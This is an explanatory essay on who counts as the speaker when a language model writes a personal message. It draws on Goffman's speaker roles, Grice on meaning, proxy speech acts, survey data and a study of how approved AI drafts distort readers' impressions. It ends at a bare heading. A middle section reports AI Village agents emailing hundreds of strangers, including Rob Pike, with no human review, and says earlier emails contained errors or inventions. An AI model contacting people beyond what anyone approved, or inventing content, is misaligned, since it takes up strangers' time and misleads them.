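# Who is speaking when a correspondent's message was written by AI?

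## What does it mean to send a message that a model wrote?

A language model is a system, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that produces text in response to instructions. Many people now use one when they write messages for work or to friends, partners and relatives. The message goes out under the sender's name, and the sender often doesn't mention the help.

The designer Neven Mrgan described receiving such a message in *How it feels to get an AI email from a friend*, an early essay that the statistics blog FlowingData (2024) quoted in June 2024. A friend sent Mrgan an email that took a few paragraphs to ask a question, then added that AI had written it. Mrgan was surprised to feel repelled, and tried to work out why by comparing the email to other things. It felt more as if the friend had asked a secretary to send a letter and sign it on the friend's behalf, or had sent a birthday card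 with only the printed greeting inside. It didn't feel as if the friend had used autocorrect, phrase completion or a grammar checker. He reasoned that those tools don't change what a person is saying and hardly affect how they say it.

Mrgan lists these together, but they are different complaints. With the secretary's letter, someone else has joined the conversation, whereas with the card nobody is there at all, and Mrgan misses the friend. Either way, a person who gets such an email can reasonably wonder whether they are still talking with their friend or with a model they never asked to hear from.

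What it means to send a message that a model wrote depends a good deal on what the model added. That is easier to judge if we know how a model turns one line of instructions into several paragraphs.

### Where the extra words come from

What the sender types or gives to the model is the prompt. The model calculates, for every word it could put next (strictly, every piece of a word), how probable that word is given the prompt and the text so far. The software picks one of the likelier candidates, adds it to the text, and the model calculates again. Written out, the probability of a whole message is a long product:

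P(message | prompt) = P(word 1 | prompt) × P(word 2 | prompt, word 1) × P(word 3 | prompt, words 1 and 2) × …

The prompt appears in every term, which keeps the message on its subject. But a one-line prompt leaves most things open. It may include the news that someone has died but nothing about who they were. A model sometimes asks the sender for more. Otherwise, it still has to produce a next word, and the probabilities for that word must come partly from something other than the prompt.

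The words in a message that a model wrote come mostly from patterns in its training text. Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, which includes condolence letters, advice on how to write them, and novels with funeral scenes. When asked for a condolence letter, the model produces what such letters tend to contain, such as that the dead person was kind and the writer is heartbroken. It seldom copies any one source.

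Developers then train the model further, toward replies that raters prefer. A rater comparing two condolence notes can tell which is warmer or reads more smoothly, but hasn't met the family and can't tell which is right about the father. This probably pushes the model toward notes that would please a stranger. The email Mrgan received fits this pattern. He found it folksy, upbeat and "pretend-excited", with none of his friend's tone or mannerisms, and guessed that the model had only a brief prompt to work from.

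Anything particular to the sender has to be supplied to the model. The sender can type it in, paste in old messages, or give the software access to a mailbox.

### Ben writes to Ana

Suppose Ana's father has died and her friend Ben wants to write to her. A model could help him at any of six levels.

| Level of help | What Ben does | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected | Writes the message and asks for a check | Fixes spelling and punctuation |
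| Rewritten | Writes the message and asks for better wording | Puts his content into new sentences |
| Expanded from notes | Jots down a few points, then reads and sends the result | Builds full paragraphs around the points |
| Generated from a one-line instruction | Types one line, then reads and sends the result | Supplies nearly all the content and wording |
| Passed on unread | Types the same line and sends the result without reading it | Supplies nearly all the content and wording |
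| Sent by an agent | Has at some point let software answer his mail | Produces a message in reply to Ana's news and sends it |

The agent in the last row is software that acts by itself and is built on a language model. Ben may not know that it has written to Ana.

Suppose Ben drafts this himself: "Im so sorry about your dad. I keep thinking of him driving us to the coast, completely lost and refusing to ask anyone. Ill call Sunday." Correcting it adds two apostrophes. Rewriting it might give: "I was so sorry to hear about your father. I often think of the day he drove us to the coast, hopelessly lost and too proud to ask for directions. I'll call you on Sunday." This is close, but "too proud" adds a small judgment of the father's character, where Ben had only described what he did. So a model can add content even when it is only supposed to change the wording.

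Now suppose Ben types only this: "write a nice message to my friend Ana, her dad died". Here is an invented reply of the usual sort, with bold for the details that Ben supplied:

> Dear **Ana**, I was heartbroken to hear about **your father**. He was such a kind and generous man, and I'll always remember how welcome he made me feel in your home. You were so strong all through his illness. Please know that I'm here for you, day or night.

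Ben told the model Ana's name, that she was his friend, and that her father had died. The model made up the rest, including a fact, a memory, a feeling and an offer. The fact is the illness, which would be a terrible mistake to mention if Ana's father died in a car crash. The memory is of a warm welcome in Ana's home, where Ben may never have been. The feeling is "heartbroken". The model had no information about Ben's feelings, although he might read the word and find that it fits. The offer is in the last sentence, and Ana could take Ben up on it at three in the morning.

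If the model had access to Ben's mailbox, it might find the trip to the coast in an old email and mention it. The note would then be accurate and sound a lot more like Ben, but Ben still would not have remembered anything. Mrgan considered a similar case, in which a future model trained on all of his friend's emails and texts could write just as the friend does. That idea saddened him more than anything else in his essay.

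### AI-mediated communication

The research term "AI-mediated communication" covers all six levels. Hancock, Naaman and Levy's *AI-Mediated Communication* (2020) defines it as communication between people in which a computational agent modifies, augments or generates messages on behalf of one of them to achieve a communication goal. This includes software that helps someone write a message to a friend, even autocorrect. It excludes the algorithms that rank a news feed, and it excludes conversations with Siri or Alexa because neither represents another person.

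When Hancock and colleagues wrote, the everyday examples were grammar correction and Gmail's suggested short replies, but they expected software to later write whole messages. They proposed several dimensions for comparing cases, two of which are useful for Ben. Magnitude is how much the software changes the message, from a spelling fix to an entirely new text. Autonomy is how far the software can act without the sender's supervision.

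Between the corrected message and the one-line instruction, magnitude is mainly what increases. After that it can hardly increase further, and autonomy increases instead. Ana could receive the same four sentences whether Ben read them before sending, didn't read them, or didn't know they existed, so nobody could determine from the text alone how much Ben had to do with it. Hancock and colleagues left open when people would see the software as a filter on a human sender, as a social agent in its own right, or as something in between.

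### How common it is

Rainie and Anderson (2026) report in *Human Purpose in Peril* that 65% of US adults surveyed in May 2026 had used a language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. In the same survey, 69% expected AI to weaken bonds between people. Far fewer people have had a model write to someone for them. In a Quinnipiac University (2026) poll released in March, 28% of American adults had used AI to write something. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), from April, 20% had used it to write an email to someone, while 52% had not and would not consider it. None of these figures distinguishes personal messages, such as an email to a grieving friend, from practical ones, such as an email to a landlord.

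But the habit is spreading. According to YouGov's *Who uses AI to write?*, the share of Americans who never write with AI fell from 60% to 51% in the year or so after August 2025, while the share who do so at least weekly rose from 12% to 17%. YouGov also asked what these people use AI for in *Writing and AI* (2025), about seven months before the April poll asked the same question, so those answers can be compared over a shorter period.

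| Among people who use AI to write | August 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reword specific sentences or phrases | 48% | 45% |
| Revise whole documents or messages | 33% | 32% |
| Have AI write parts of documents or messages | 35% | 38% |
| Have AI write the whole text, then edit and send it | 18% | 22% |
| Have AI write the whole text and send it without editing | 8% | 14% |

People still use AI more often to change their own text than to write a whole one. The last row changed most, but only about four in ten adults write with AI, so 14% of them is roughly 6% of all adults. With groups this small, some of the rise may be noise. "Without editing" is also ambiguous, because Ben could have read the draft and found nothing to change, or never read it.

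ChatGPT conversations up to mid-2025 show a similar pattern. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified a large sample of them and found that the share of use outside work had grown from 53% to more than 70%. In about two-thirds of writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to modify text they provided. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard concluded that the average professional uses ChatGPT more as an editor than as a ghostwriter.

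That description may be slightly too reassuring for personal messages, because the two-thirds includes translating and summarizing, and the text a user pastes in may be somebody else's. The gap is small between narrower categories from the same data. Requests to edit or critique a text made up 10.6% of all messages, and requests to produce personal writing or communication from a prompt made up 8%. Writing was still one of the three leading uses in 2026, according to OpenAI (2026).

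Epoch AI found that workers use 66% of AI outputs of all kinds, not just messages, as they are or with minor revisions, although they leave only 6% completely unchanged. In a YouGov survey, 28% of Americans said they would definitely or probably let AI handle their calls and messages and reply for them without oversight.

Surveys provide little detail about the personal messages people write with AI. ABC News' *Is it OK to have AI text your boyfriend?* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, describes a box that the artist Olivia Tai set up in a San Francisco park for passersby to confess their AI secrets. One person had AI write a breakup text, another used ChatGPT for every text to a boyfriend, and a third used it for a letter for the 80th birthday of a girlfriend's grandmother. Somebody had used it to win an argument. Tai took the confessions as a sign of at least a little guilt,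 but thought some personal uses could be fine, such as help for people with dyslexia or for couples who don't share a native language.

### Truth, ownership and care

People who object to these messages often talk about lying, but dishonesty can't be all that bothers people. The investor Paul Graham, in a post that Willison (2026) quoted, wrote of emails that a human signs and AI writes: "It feels like being lied to." A startup founder's email to Graham might contain no false statement about the company, so any lie would be in the signature, which Graham takes as a claim to have written the email. Mrgan's friend made no such claim and disclosed the AI's role in the email itself, yet Mrgan was still repelled. It therefore helps to separate three questions.

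One question is whether the message is true. In the note to Ana, this covers the illness, the welcome in her home, and whether Ben was heartbroken. A second is whether the message is Ben's, meaning that he is the one telling Ana these things and will stand by them. People can stand behind words that someone else composed, as the sociologist Erving Goffman pointed out long before language models existed. A third is whether Ben cared, which concerns his state of mind and perhaps the trouble he took. *Why Are People Using AI to Text Their Friends?*, by the essayist Terry Nguyen, is mostly about this question. Nguyen began to suspect that an old friend was using ChatGPT to write emails, because they expressed difficult emotions too easily. She argues that relationships depend on an exchange of effort, interest and vulnerability as much as on the words.

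Whether a message is true, whether the sender wrote it, and whether he cared about it are separate questions that can have almost any combination of answers, with or without a model. Ben could write to Ana by hand that flu kept him from the funeral when he simply hadn't wanted to go. He could type "so sorry, thinking of you" in a checkout line, which would be true enough and in his own words, and forget about it before he had paid. Or he could be dyslexic and afraid of hurting her, and spend an hour with a model, rejecting drafts until he had a note that he meant. Few of the words would be his, but it would be odd to say that he hadn't cared. Conversely, the agent with access to his mailbox could send Ana a fully accurate story of the drive to the coast while Ben was asleep and hadn't yet heard that her father was dead.

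## Who is the speaker when the sender did not choose the words?

In most conversations, the person who says a sentence also composed it and believes it, so the word "speaker" is enough. *Forms of Talk* (Goffman, 1981) divides the speaker into three roles because one person doesn't always fill them all. The animator produces the words, as a loudspeaker does. The author chooses the sentiments and the words that express them. The principal is the person whose position the words establish, "someone who is committed to what the words say". When a clerk reads a witness's deposition aloud in court, the clerk is the animator, and the witness is the author and the principal.

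When Ben writes to Ana without help, he fills all three roles. The more a model does for him, the fewer he fills. In an email, the animator does little except send it. The author chooses both the sentiments and the wording, and the table gives each a column because a model can take over the wording without taking over the sentiments.

| Level of help | Who sends it (animator) | Source of the sentiments (author) | Source of the wording (author) | Whose position it is (principal) |
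|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected | Ben | Ben | Ben | Ben |
| Rewritten | Ben | Ben | Mostly the model | Ben |
| Expanded from notes | Ben | Ben's notes, plus the model's additions | Mostly the model | Ben, except perhaps for the additions |
| Generated from a one-line instruction | Ben | The model | The model | Ben, if reading and sending it is enough |
| Passed on unread | Ben | The model | The model | Unclear |
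| Sent by an agent | The agent | The model | The model | Unclear |

Some philosophers would object to listing the model in the author columns. Van Woudenberg, Ranalli and Bracker (2024), in *Authorship and ChatGPT*, argue that ChatGPT isn't the author of anything. By their definition, an author intends to write, knows what the text is about and writes in their own words. Readers can also praise or blame an author and ask what a passage meant. They think a text from ChatGPT has no author until a person makes it their own. If they are right, Mrgan's email from a friend was closer to the birthday card than to the secretary's letter, because the conversation had no third party.

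The principal's role is harder to assign. Goffman's principal is the person whose beliefs the words express and whom the words commit. *Participation* (Goodwin, 2004) describes the principal as the party socially responsible for what is said. Belief and commitment usually go together, but they don't in the note that the model wrote from one line. "I'm here for you, day or night" commits Ben, at least in Ana's eyes. He is also responsible for "You were so strong all through his illness," but it doesn't express a belief of his, since he had no idea whether there had been an illness.

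*Determining Accountability in AI-Assisted Scholarship*, which applies Goffman's roles to academic writing, concludes that a model can take over much of the author's role while a human principal must remain accountable. That seems a good rule for deciding whom to blame, but it doesn't help readers tell whose beliefs they are reading.

Goffman also noticed that the "I" in a sentence is a kind of character, which he called a figure. When someone says "I once lived that sort of life", the "I" is an earlier self, connected to the person now talking only by biography. The note to Ana also has a figure, a Ben who visited her home and felt welcome there. If Ben never went, this figure is fictional, but Ana can't tell that from the sentence.

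For *Når ChatGPT tager ordet* ("When ChatGPT takes the floor"), Larsen interviewed three people who had drafted emails with ChatGPT. They first regarded it as a mere tool, but came to feel detached from emails that didn't sound like them. ChatGPT hadn't changed their core views, so they were still principals, but they no longer felt like authors. Three interviews can't show how common this feeling is.

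### Can Ben mean a sentence he didn't write?

Goffman's roles describe who did what, while the philosopher Paul Grice asked what a person must have in mind to mean something. His subject was speaker meaning, or what a person intends to get across, as distinct from what the words mean. The sentence "It's cold in here" is about temperature, but the person who says it may mean that somebody should close the window.

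Green and Michel (2022), in *What Might Machines Mean?*, summarize Grice's account as an intention with another intention inside it. For Ben to mean that he is sorry, he must send the message intending

1. that Ana come to believe he is sorry, and
2. that she come to believe it partly because she recognizes that he intends her to.

The second condition excludes tricks. In one of Grice's examples, a man secretly leaves someone else's handkerchief at a crime scene so that the police will suspect its owner. He intends to produce a belief, but he doesn't mean anything by the handkerchief, because the plan works only if the police don't recognize his intention.

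Neither condition requires Ben to have composed the sentence. Hardly anyone who writes "I'm sorry for your loss" composed the phrase, but they can still mean it. If Ben reads the generated note, finds that "heartbroken" is accurate, and sends it to let Ana know, he means that he is heartbroken. This leaves open whether approving the draft makes all of it his own.

Now suppose Ben skims the note, reading only the first and last sentences. He can mean those two, but he can't intend Ana to believe that he knows about an illness if he doesn't know the note mentions one. Grice's test therefore applies to each sentence separately, and a skimmed note may contain some sentences that Ben means and others that he doesn't, which Ana can't tell apart.

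If he reads none of the note, he doesn't mean any of its sentences. A blanket intention that Ana should believe whatever it says would hardly help. The note says that he will always remember her father's welcome, and a person can hardly intend someone to believe in a particular memory without having any memory in mind. People who sign contracts unread are still bound by the terms, so someone can be committed to a sentence without having meant it.

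Ben may still mean something by sending the unread note. He may intend Ana to see that he is thinking of her and that he wants her to know it, as he might by sending flowers. But unlike flowers, the note contains four sentences, which Ana will read as things Ben wanted to tell her. In the agent's case, Ben hasn't even heard that her father is dead and has no intention toward her at all.

Recipients care whether the sender chose the words. In an essay published by BECID, a Baltic center that works against disinformation, someone who was leaving a job describes receiving a warm farewell email with phrases such as "a void that will be felt deeply". The recipient felt guilty about going, then grew suspicious and ran the text through an AI detector, which rated it 98.99% AI-generated. The recipient was relieved but also disappointed, having hoped that the sender meant it. Even a perfect detector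 couldn't have shown whether the sender did, since the sender might have read the phrase about the void and meant it.

So Grice's test depends on something that recipients can't observe. Cousens describes the problem this causes for email in *Large Language Models in Large Language Games*. If promises, orders and job offers require an intention, then recipients who can no longer be confident that a person with an intention wrote the email can't be confident that they were promised, ordered or offered anything. People could stop treating such emails as real promises unless they know that a human wrote them, or they could accept that software can make promises and give up the idea that a promise needs a speaker's intention.

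Cousens would drop the requirement of intention. He suggests that what an utterance does depends on how it changes the "conversational score", the philosopher David Lewis's term for the running record of what the participants can treat as said. On this approach, Ben has made Ana an offer once "day or night" is in the conversation, whatever he intended. This protects Ana, who can take the email at face value, but it is harder on Ben, who may have offered something without ever finding out. The approach also doesn't help the recipient of the farewell email, who wasn't asking whether the sender had performed a farewell.

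### Secretaries, speechwriters, cards and interpreters

People sent messages in other people's words long before language models, and usually nobody felt deceived. These older cases differ in how much the recipient knows about who wrote the message and how much control the sender has over what it says.

| Message | What the recipient usually knows | What the sender controls |
|---|---|---|
| Letter from a secretary | That a secretary may have drafted it | The substance, and whether to sign |
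| Ghostwritten speech | That politicians often use speechwriters | The position, the choice of writer, and any changes |
| Greeting card | That a stranger wrote the printed verse | Which card to buy, and what to add by hand |
| Speech through an interpreter | That the interpreter is choosing the words | The content, but often not the accuracy of the translation |
| Ben's note from a one-line instruction | Nothing about how he made it, unless he tells her | The prompt, any changes, and whether to send |

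The interpreter is the most complicated of these cases but causes the least confusion. Goffman points out that a politician speaking through an interpreter may be reading words that somebody else wrote. At least three people then shape what the audience hears, yet everybody knows that the politician is the principal. Using someone else's words needn't obscure who is speaking, as long as the audience knows roughly who did what. A friend's letter of condolence comes with no such understanding, so Ana will assume that Ben filled all three roles.

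Van Woudenberg and colleagues ask readers to imagine a snail on a beach whose trail happens to read "I love you". Nobody would take this for a declaration of love, but it becomes one if your partner writes "Really!" beside it and signs. Likewise, a rack of cards in a shop that say "You can do it!" encourages no one until somebody they know signs a card and gives it to them. A signature can turn text addressed to no one into a message from a particular person. The card's recipient can also see which part the sender wrote, and knows not to credit them with the printed words. Ana can't make this distinction in Ben's note, because the generated sentences look like ones he might have written.

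The secretary is the closest comparison, partly because secretaries also work at several levels. Van Woudenberg and colleagues, following the philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff, describe a range. At one end, an executive dictates a letter and the secretary leaves out the "um"s. Further along, the executive gives only the gist, "Tell them that there is a meeting tomorrow morning", and the secretary turns it into a proper notice with a time. At the other end, the secretary writes without instruction because he or she knows the executive's mind.

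Ben's one-line instruction resembles the gist, but his agent is in the position of the secretary who needs no instruction. A secretary earns that position over years of working for Ben, and by then would know whether he had ever been to Ana's house, and could ask him if in doubt. A model has this information only if Ben has written it down somewhere the model can read.

### Software that speaks for someone

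The trusted secretary is a problem for Grice's account because the executive may never read the letter, and so can't mean its sentences, but the letter still counts as the executive's. Philosophers call this a proxy speech act, in which one party asserts, promises or requests something on behalf of another. A spokesperson who announces that the city council approves the money for a bus station hasn't approved anything, and may have voted against it.

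Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, extends the idea to software. In his example, a father, Bart, sends his eight-year-old daughter, Lisa, to buy whole wheat flour. Bart doesn't know the price or the brands, so he leaves those details to her. Lisa must be able to talk to a shopkeeper about flour, but she doesn't need an adult's general competence. If someone later asks why they bought whole wheat, the question goes to Bart. Nickel proposes the same division for machines, where the software supplies the content and form of an utterance, but a person or company is responsible for it. He calls it absurd to hold a computer accountable for a promise.

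Nickel had in mind programs that give route directions or report on a patient's condition, and he didn't think every device would qualify. A thermometer doesn't, because it contributes nothing original. The software has to produce messages of its own, fit them to the situation, and respond to evidence about what is true. It must also be capable of insincerity in some sense. His example is a navigation system whose designers, paid by a coffee company, make it misstate the fastest route so that drivers pass the company's shops.

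Green and Michel explain why a proxy doesn't need Grice's nested intention. Their example is a letter from the Missouri tax office to a taxpayer who has paid $1,234 but owes $1,432, and must pay the remaining $198 by June 30. The official who writes it may not be thinking about whether this taxpayer will recognize anyone's intentions. The letter is still an assertion, a request and a warning from the state, because the official is only putting into words a commitment the state had already made. A government that taxes income at 6% is committed to demanding $3,000 from someone who earns $50,000, even before anyone has done the calculation.

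Their argument, together with a point they take from Nickel, yields three conditions:

- The principal has authorized the proxy to speak on its behalf.
- What the proxy says falls within what the principal is already committed to.
- The proxy can represent the principal's aims accurately. Otherwise the principal might as well record a message and play it back.

For a machine, they add the requirement that it have objectives, though it can do without Grice's nested intention. Having objectives means that it represents how things are and how they are to be changed, and acts accordingly. They doubt that a speed camera that mails out fines qualifies, but they think a police robot would if it could question a driver and then decide between a warning and a fine of up to €20. In 2022 they described such robots as technologically possible but did not claim that anyone had built one.

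The conditions work well for some of Ben's mail. Suppose he has told his agent to accept any lunch invitation for a day when his calendar is free. Ana suggests Thursday, and the agent replies that Thursday is fine. Ben's rule had already settled the reply, so he has accepted her invitation even though he doesn't know it yet.

Rules set in advance work badly for the condolence note, because no such rule could commit Ben to having felt welcome in Ana's home. He could tell the agent to say whatever seems kind, but that would permit nearly anything without committing him to any particular statement or giving the agent any information about him. The same software can therefore be his proxy when it writes "Thursday is fine" but not when it writes "I'll always remember how welcome he made me feel", even in the same email.

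### When nobody can answer for a sentence

Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, objects that the proxy view leaves nobody responsible for some utterances. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when something goes wrong and people look for someone to hold responsible, but nobody controlled the event or could have foreseen it. The usual examples are self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. Löhr finds another kind of gap in speech, because a promise creates an obligation to one particular person. If Ben promises to mow Ana's lawn and doesn't, he has let Ana down, and she can complain in a way that a passerby can't.

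Löhr's main example is an imaginary home assistant that learns from its user. It promises to buy a product as soon as Amazon starts selling it, and then doesn't. Amazon would be responsible for a defective device, but this one isn't defective; it is still learning, as the manual said it would be. Neither Amazon nor its engineers made the promise or could have predicted it. Löhr accepts the proxy view for simple orders. If a customer asks the assistant for chocolate and gets socks, Amazon owes the apology. For the broken promise, he sees only two options. Either we broaden the idea of responsibility to cover the assistant, or we conclude that it never promised anything, which leaves us without words for what it did.

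This objection has less force when the message goes out in a person's name. The owner of the home assistant bought a product that learns by making mistakes, and in that sense agreed to them, but Ana never agreed to any. Ben couldn't excuse the message by telling her that his agent was still learning how to talk about dead parents. He may not have foreseen the sentence about the illness, but anyone who lets software answer his mail can foresee that it will sometimes write something he wouldn't.

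A smaller gap remains, because Ana can blame Ben for the sentence but no one can explain it to her as its author. Van Woudenberg and colleagues distinguish the responsibility of an author, who must answer for what a text says, from the responsibility of those who made it possible for the text to exist. Suppose Ana asks Ben how he knew about the illness, which she had told hardly anyone about. He can explain how the sentence reached her and apologize for it, but he can't tell her what he meant by it, because he didn't mean anything.

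### A meeting time, a promise, an apology and condolences

How much this matters depends on what the sentence was for. If the message says that the funeral is on Friday at two, Ana's other friends need the time to be right and want to know whom to blame if it's wrong. Van Woudenberg and colleagues use the philosopher William Alston's account of assertion, in which a person asserts something by presenting it explicitly and taking responsibility for its truth. Ben can do that for a time that software copied from a calendar, whatever he feels.

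A promise requires more. On Alston's account, someone who promises to do something takes responsibility for being able to do it, for the other person's wanting it done, and for intending to do it, and also comes under an obligation. "Taking responsibility" here means being open to blame. If Ben sends Ana a note without reading it, and it includes "I'll call you on Sunday", he may well be open to blame, and in that sense the promise is his. But he doesn't intend to call, because he doesn't know that he said he would. Ana expects a call, and he can keep the promise only by accident.

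Green and Michel write that a sincere apology requires regret or remorse, and that sincere sympathy requires feeling sympathetic. They conclude that a machine without experiences can offer neither sincerely, and they doubt that their own proxy view applies in these cases. Ben does have feelings, so he can apologize in words that a model wrote. To do so sincerely, though, he has to know what he is apologizing for. If he missed the funeral and a model he didn't supervise generates a message to Ana about how much he regrets it, he may really feel that regret, but it isn't what produced the message. An insincere apology is still an apology of a sort, which is why people accept them at work every day, but a friend would probably want a sincere one.

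Condolences depend on the feeling even more. Ben can correct a wrong meeting time or keep a promise late, and his apology may come with some attempt to put things right. But a condolence note contains almost nothing that Ana could use or check, so without Ben's sympathy it is only a courtesy.

In February 2023, after a fatal shooting at Michigan State University, Vanderbilt University sent students an email about the importance of taking care of each other. Stuff's *If using ChatGPT is cheating, what about ghostwriting?* (2026) recounts that a note in tiny type at the bottom said the text was paraphrased from ChatGPT. Students objected immediately, and one senior complained that the university had used a computer "because you can't be bothered to reflect on it yourself". The university apologized and opened an investigation. Statements like this often come from a communications office, and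 few students would expect a dean to have written every word, but a staff writer would at least have had to think about the shooting while writing the email.

### Messages that nobody saw before they went out

A sender can go from drafting with a model to letting it write alone without ever deciding to. Ben might check every draft at first, then only the long ones, and then switch on automatic replies before a vacation. Seberger, Datta Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Communicative surrogates and the ethics of LLM-mediated communication*, observe that nothing clearly signals when delegation becomes substitution. The academic workers they interviewed in ChatGPT's early days worried less about its accuracy than about what kind of participant it had become.

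On Christmas Day 2025, the programmer Rob Pike, who helped create the Go language and the UTF-8 text encoding, received an email expressing "deep gratitude" for his work. It was signed with the name of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model. Pike replied on social media with a string of obscenities and wrote that he couldn't remember the last time he was so angry.

The software developer Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, used the agent's logs to reconstruct how it came to email Pike. The nonprofit Sage runs a project called AI Village, in which several agents have computers, email accounts and a group chat and pursue a goal in public. That week's goal was "Do random acts of kindness". The agent had found Pike's address in the public record of a change to Go's code. Six minutes after noting this in its log, it had written six paragraphs, clicked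 "Send", and checked that the count of sent emails had risen from 58 to 59. It recorded Pike as its third act, after two other programming language designers, and began looking for a fourth.

No person chose Pike as a recipient or saw the email before it was sent. According to the organizers' own record, AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the agents worked almost entirely autonomously and sent hundreds of unsolicited emails of appreciation before recipients complained. Earlier that autumn, agents in the same project had sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists, most containing errors or inventions. Willison objected to the organizers letting software write to strangers without human review, whether or not the emails contained mistakes. He thought the decision to take up a stranger's time should be left to people.

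The agent sent the email to Pike, and the model supplied its sentiments and wording, but the principal is hard to find. Sage had asked for kindness in general and had no position on Plan 9, one of the operating systems that the email praised. Some people online blamed Anthropic, which had nothing to do with the experiment. The agent's log of what was done and what remained looks much like the objectives that Green and Michel require of a machine proxy, but no person had felt the gratitude that the agent, as a proxy, would have been expressing on their behalf.

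Löhr's gap was only partial in this case, though, because a person did answer for the email being sent. Adam Binksmith, one of the project's creators, replied publicly to Willison, conceded that the organizers should probably have acted sooner, and said they had told the agents to stop sending unsolicited email. The email also identified its source, so Pike knew what he was reading, whereas a note from Ben's agent would arrive under Ben's name.

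By 2026 some agents were writing to strangers and stating that they did not speak for a principal. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, Schneier (2026), a well-known writer on computer security, reproduces an email he received from a sender that described itself as "an autonomous Claude instance, not a person operating one". It said it had a server, a digital wallet holding $4.75, and 24 hours to raise the balance to $10. One of its rules was not to borrow its operator's identity, so it could not speak as the operator's proxy. If the account is accurate, someone provided the money and set the goal but arranged not to be the one speaking.

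Courts have to answer such questions when money is involved. In 2013 Nickel imagined a company whose ticket-selling software failed to account for a price rise. The company then argued that the sales weren't binding because they didn't reflect its intentions. A similar argument later came up in a real case. Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after traveling. The airline refused to pay and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and ordered the airline to compensate him.

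American law had dealt with contracts between machines well before that. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that nearly every state has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed their actions. The official commentary treats a program as the tool of the person who uses it, so its actions count as that person's. But the Act covers only business, commercial and governmental dealings. If Ana offered to sell her father's car and Ben's agent accepted by email, Ben might have a contract to buy it, but the Act would not apply to the condolences in the same email.

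## Does approving a draft make it the sender's own?

On the adoption view, a text belongs to the sender if they read it and stand by it, whoever composed it. Ben can therefore claim the note to Ana as his own if he read it, agreed with it and put his name to it, even if he typed only one line to get it. On this view, the note isn't his if he sends it unread or leaves it to an agent.

This view explains why a signed greeting card is a message from the person who signed it, and why voters hold a minister to a speech that someone else drafted. Academic publishing already works in a similar way. *Authorship without writing* (Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) compares a researcher who uses a model with a senior author, who in many fields directs and approves a paper that others draft. It concludes that either this use of a model is legitimate or the accepted criteria for authorship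 need fundamental revision. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) relies on the same idea in its closing statement, which says that generative models helped with editing, translation and counterarguments, but that the author reviewed and revised all the final wording and "remains fully responsible" for it.

A signature doesn't show how carefully the signer read, though. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) points out that leaving the model's name off a text doesn't mean that the researcher has taken on the reasons behind the model's sentences. So the adoption view depends on what senders do with a draft before they send it. Ben might check every sentence against what he knows and feels and change whatever doesn't fit, or he might just look for something to object to, find nothing, and send it.

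### What 1,501 writers approved

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, measured what gets past people when they approve AI drafts. In their main study, 1,501 UK adults each gave their opinion on three political propositions, such as whether the UK should make COVID-19 vaccination mandatory. For each proposition, the writers went through four steps:

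1. They rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons as bullet points, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words.
2. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT generated another paragraph from the rating, the bullet points or the writer's paragraph. In the last case, the researchers told the model either to "improve" the paragraph or to "rewrite" it.
3. The writers edited the AI paragraph until they felt that it reflected their opinion.
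4. They chose which of the two paragraphs they would rather use to explain their opinion to someone.

A separate group of 10,017 readers, who didn't know that AI was involved, then rated the paragraphs on 29 attributes, such as how extreme the opinion seemed and how educated the writer seemed. For each attribute, the researchers compared the ratings of AI-assisted paragraphs with those of paragraphs the same people had written alone, and called any systematic difference a distortion. For example, if a group of writers averaged 60 for confidence on their own paragraphs and 68 on the AI-assisted ones, the distortion would be 8 points.

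The writers edited the AI paragraph in only 23% of cases, and a typical edit left about 96% of the text unchanged. They preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases and their own in 16%, with no preference in the rest. Convenience can hardly explain this preference, because they had already written their own paragraph.

On the adoption view, most of these paragraphs belonged to the writers, who had read them, could have changed them, and chose to stand by them. But readers got a different impression of the same people.

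| What readers judged | Change with AI assistance |
|---|---|
| How extreme the political opinion was | +4.5 points |
| How confident the writer was | +7.8 points |
| How informative the paragraph was | +23.4 points |
| How clear the paragraph was | +9.5 points |
| How optimistic the writer was | +9.6 points |
| How much anger the writer expressed | −3.7 points |
| How educated the writer was | Odds of a higher rating 5.3 times as high |
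| How high the writer's income was | Odds of a higher rating 4.4 times as high |

These figures include the writers' edits but exclude cases where writers preferred their own paragraph, which they would presumably have sent instead. All 29 differences were statistically significant, but with so many ratings, even a very small difference can be. For example, readers saw AI-assisted writers as only 0.8 points less open to changing their minds.

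Gains in perceived confidence also varied widely around the average. Writers whose own paragraphs made them seem unusually unsure gained about 18 points, while those who already seemed very sure gained fewer than 3. As a result, the writers seemed more alike than they had in their own words. A hesitant person who approves an AI draft may therefore seem much more certain than the table suggests.

The model's input affected distortion more than the choice of model did. All three models had average distortions between 8.6 and 8.8 points. The next table gives the average distortion for each input, regardless of direction, across the 20 attributes that readers rated from 0 to 100.

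| What the model received | Closest level of help for Ben | Average distortion |
|---|---|---|
| A rating of agreement | Generated from a one-line instruction | 10.5 points |
| Bullet points | Expanded from notes | 10.2 points |
| A full paragraph to improve | Rewritten | 6.0 points |
| A full paragraph to rewrite | Rewritten | 4.8 points |

The bullet points helped surprisingly little. They gave the model the writer's reasons, but readers' impressions shifted almost as much as when the model had only a number. Perhaps bullet points convey what a person thinks but not how firmly they think it or in what tone they would say it. A full paragraph does convey these things, and when the model had one, the distortion was about half as large. This difference matters for any rule about how much of a message has to come from the sender.

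### Changes in a grammar check

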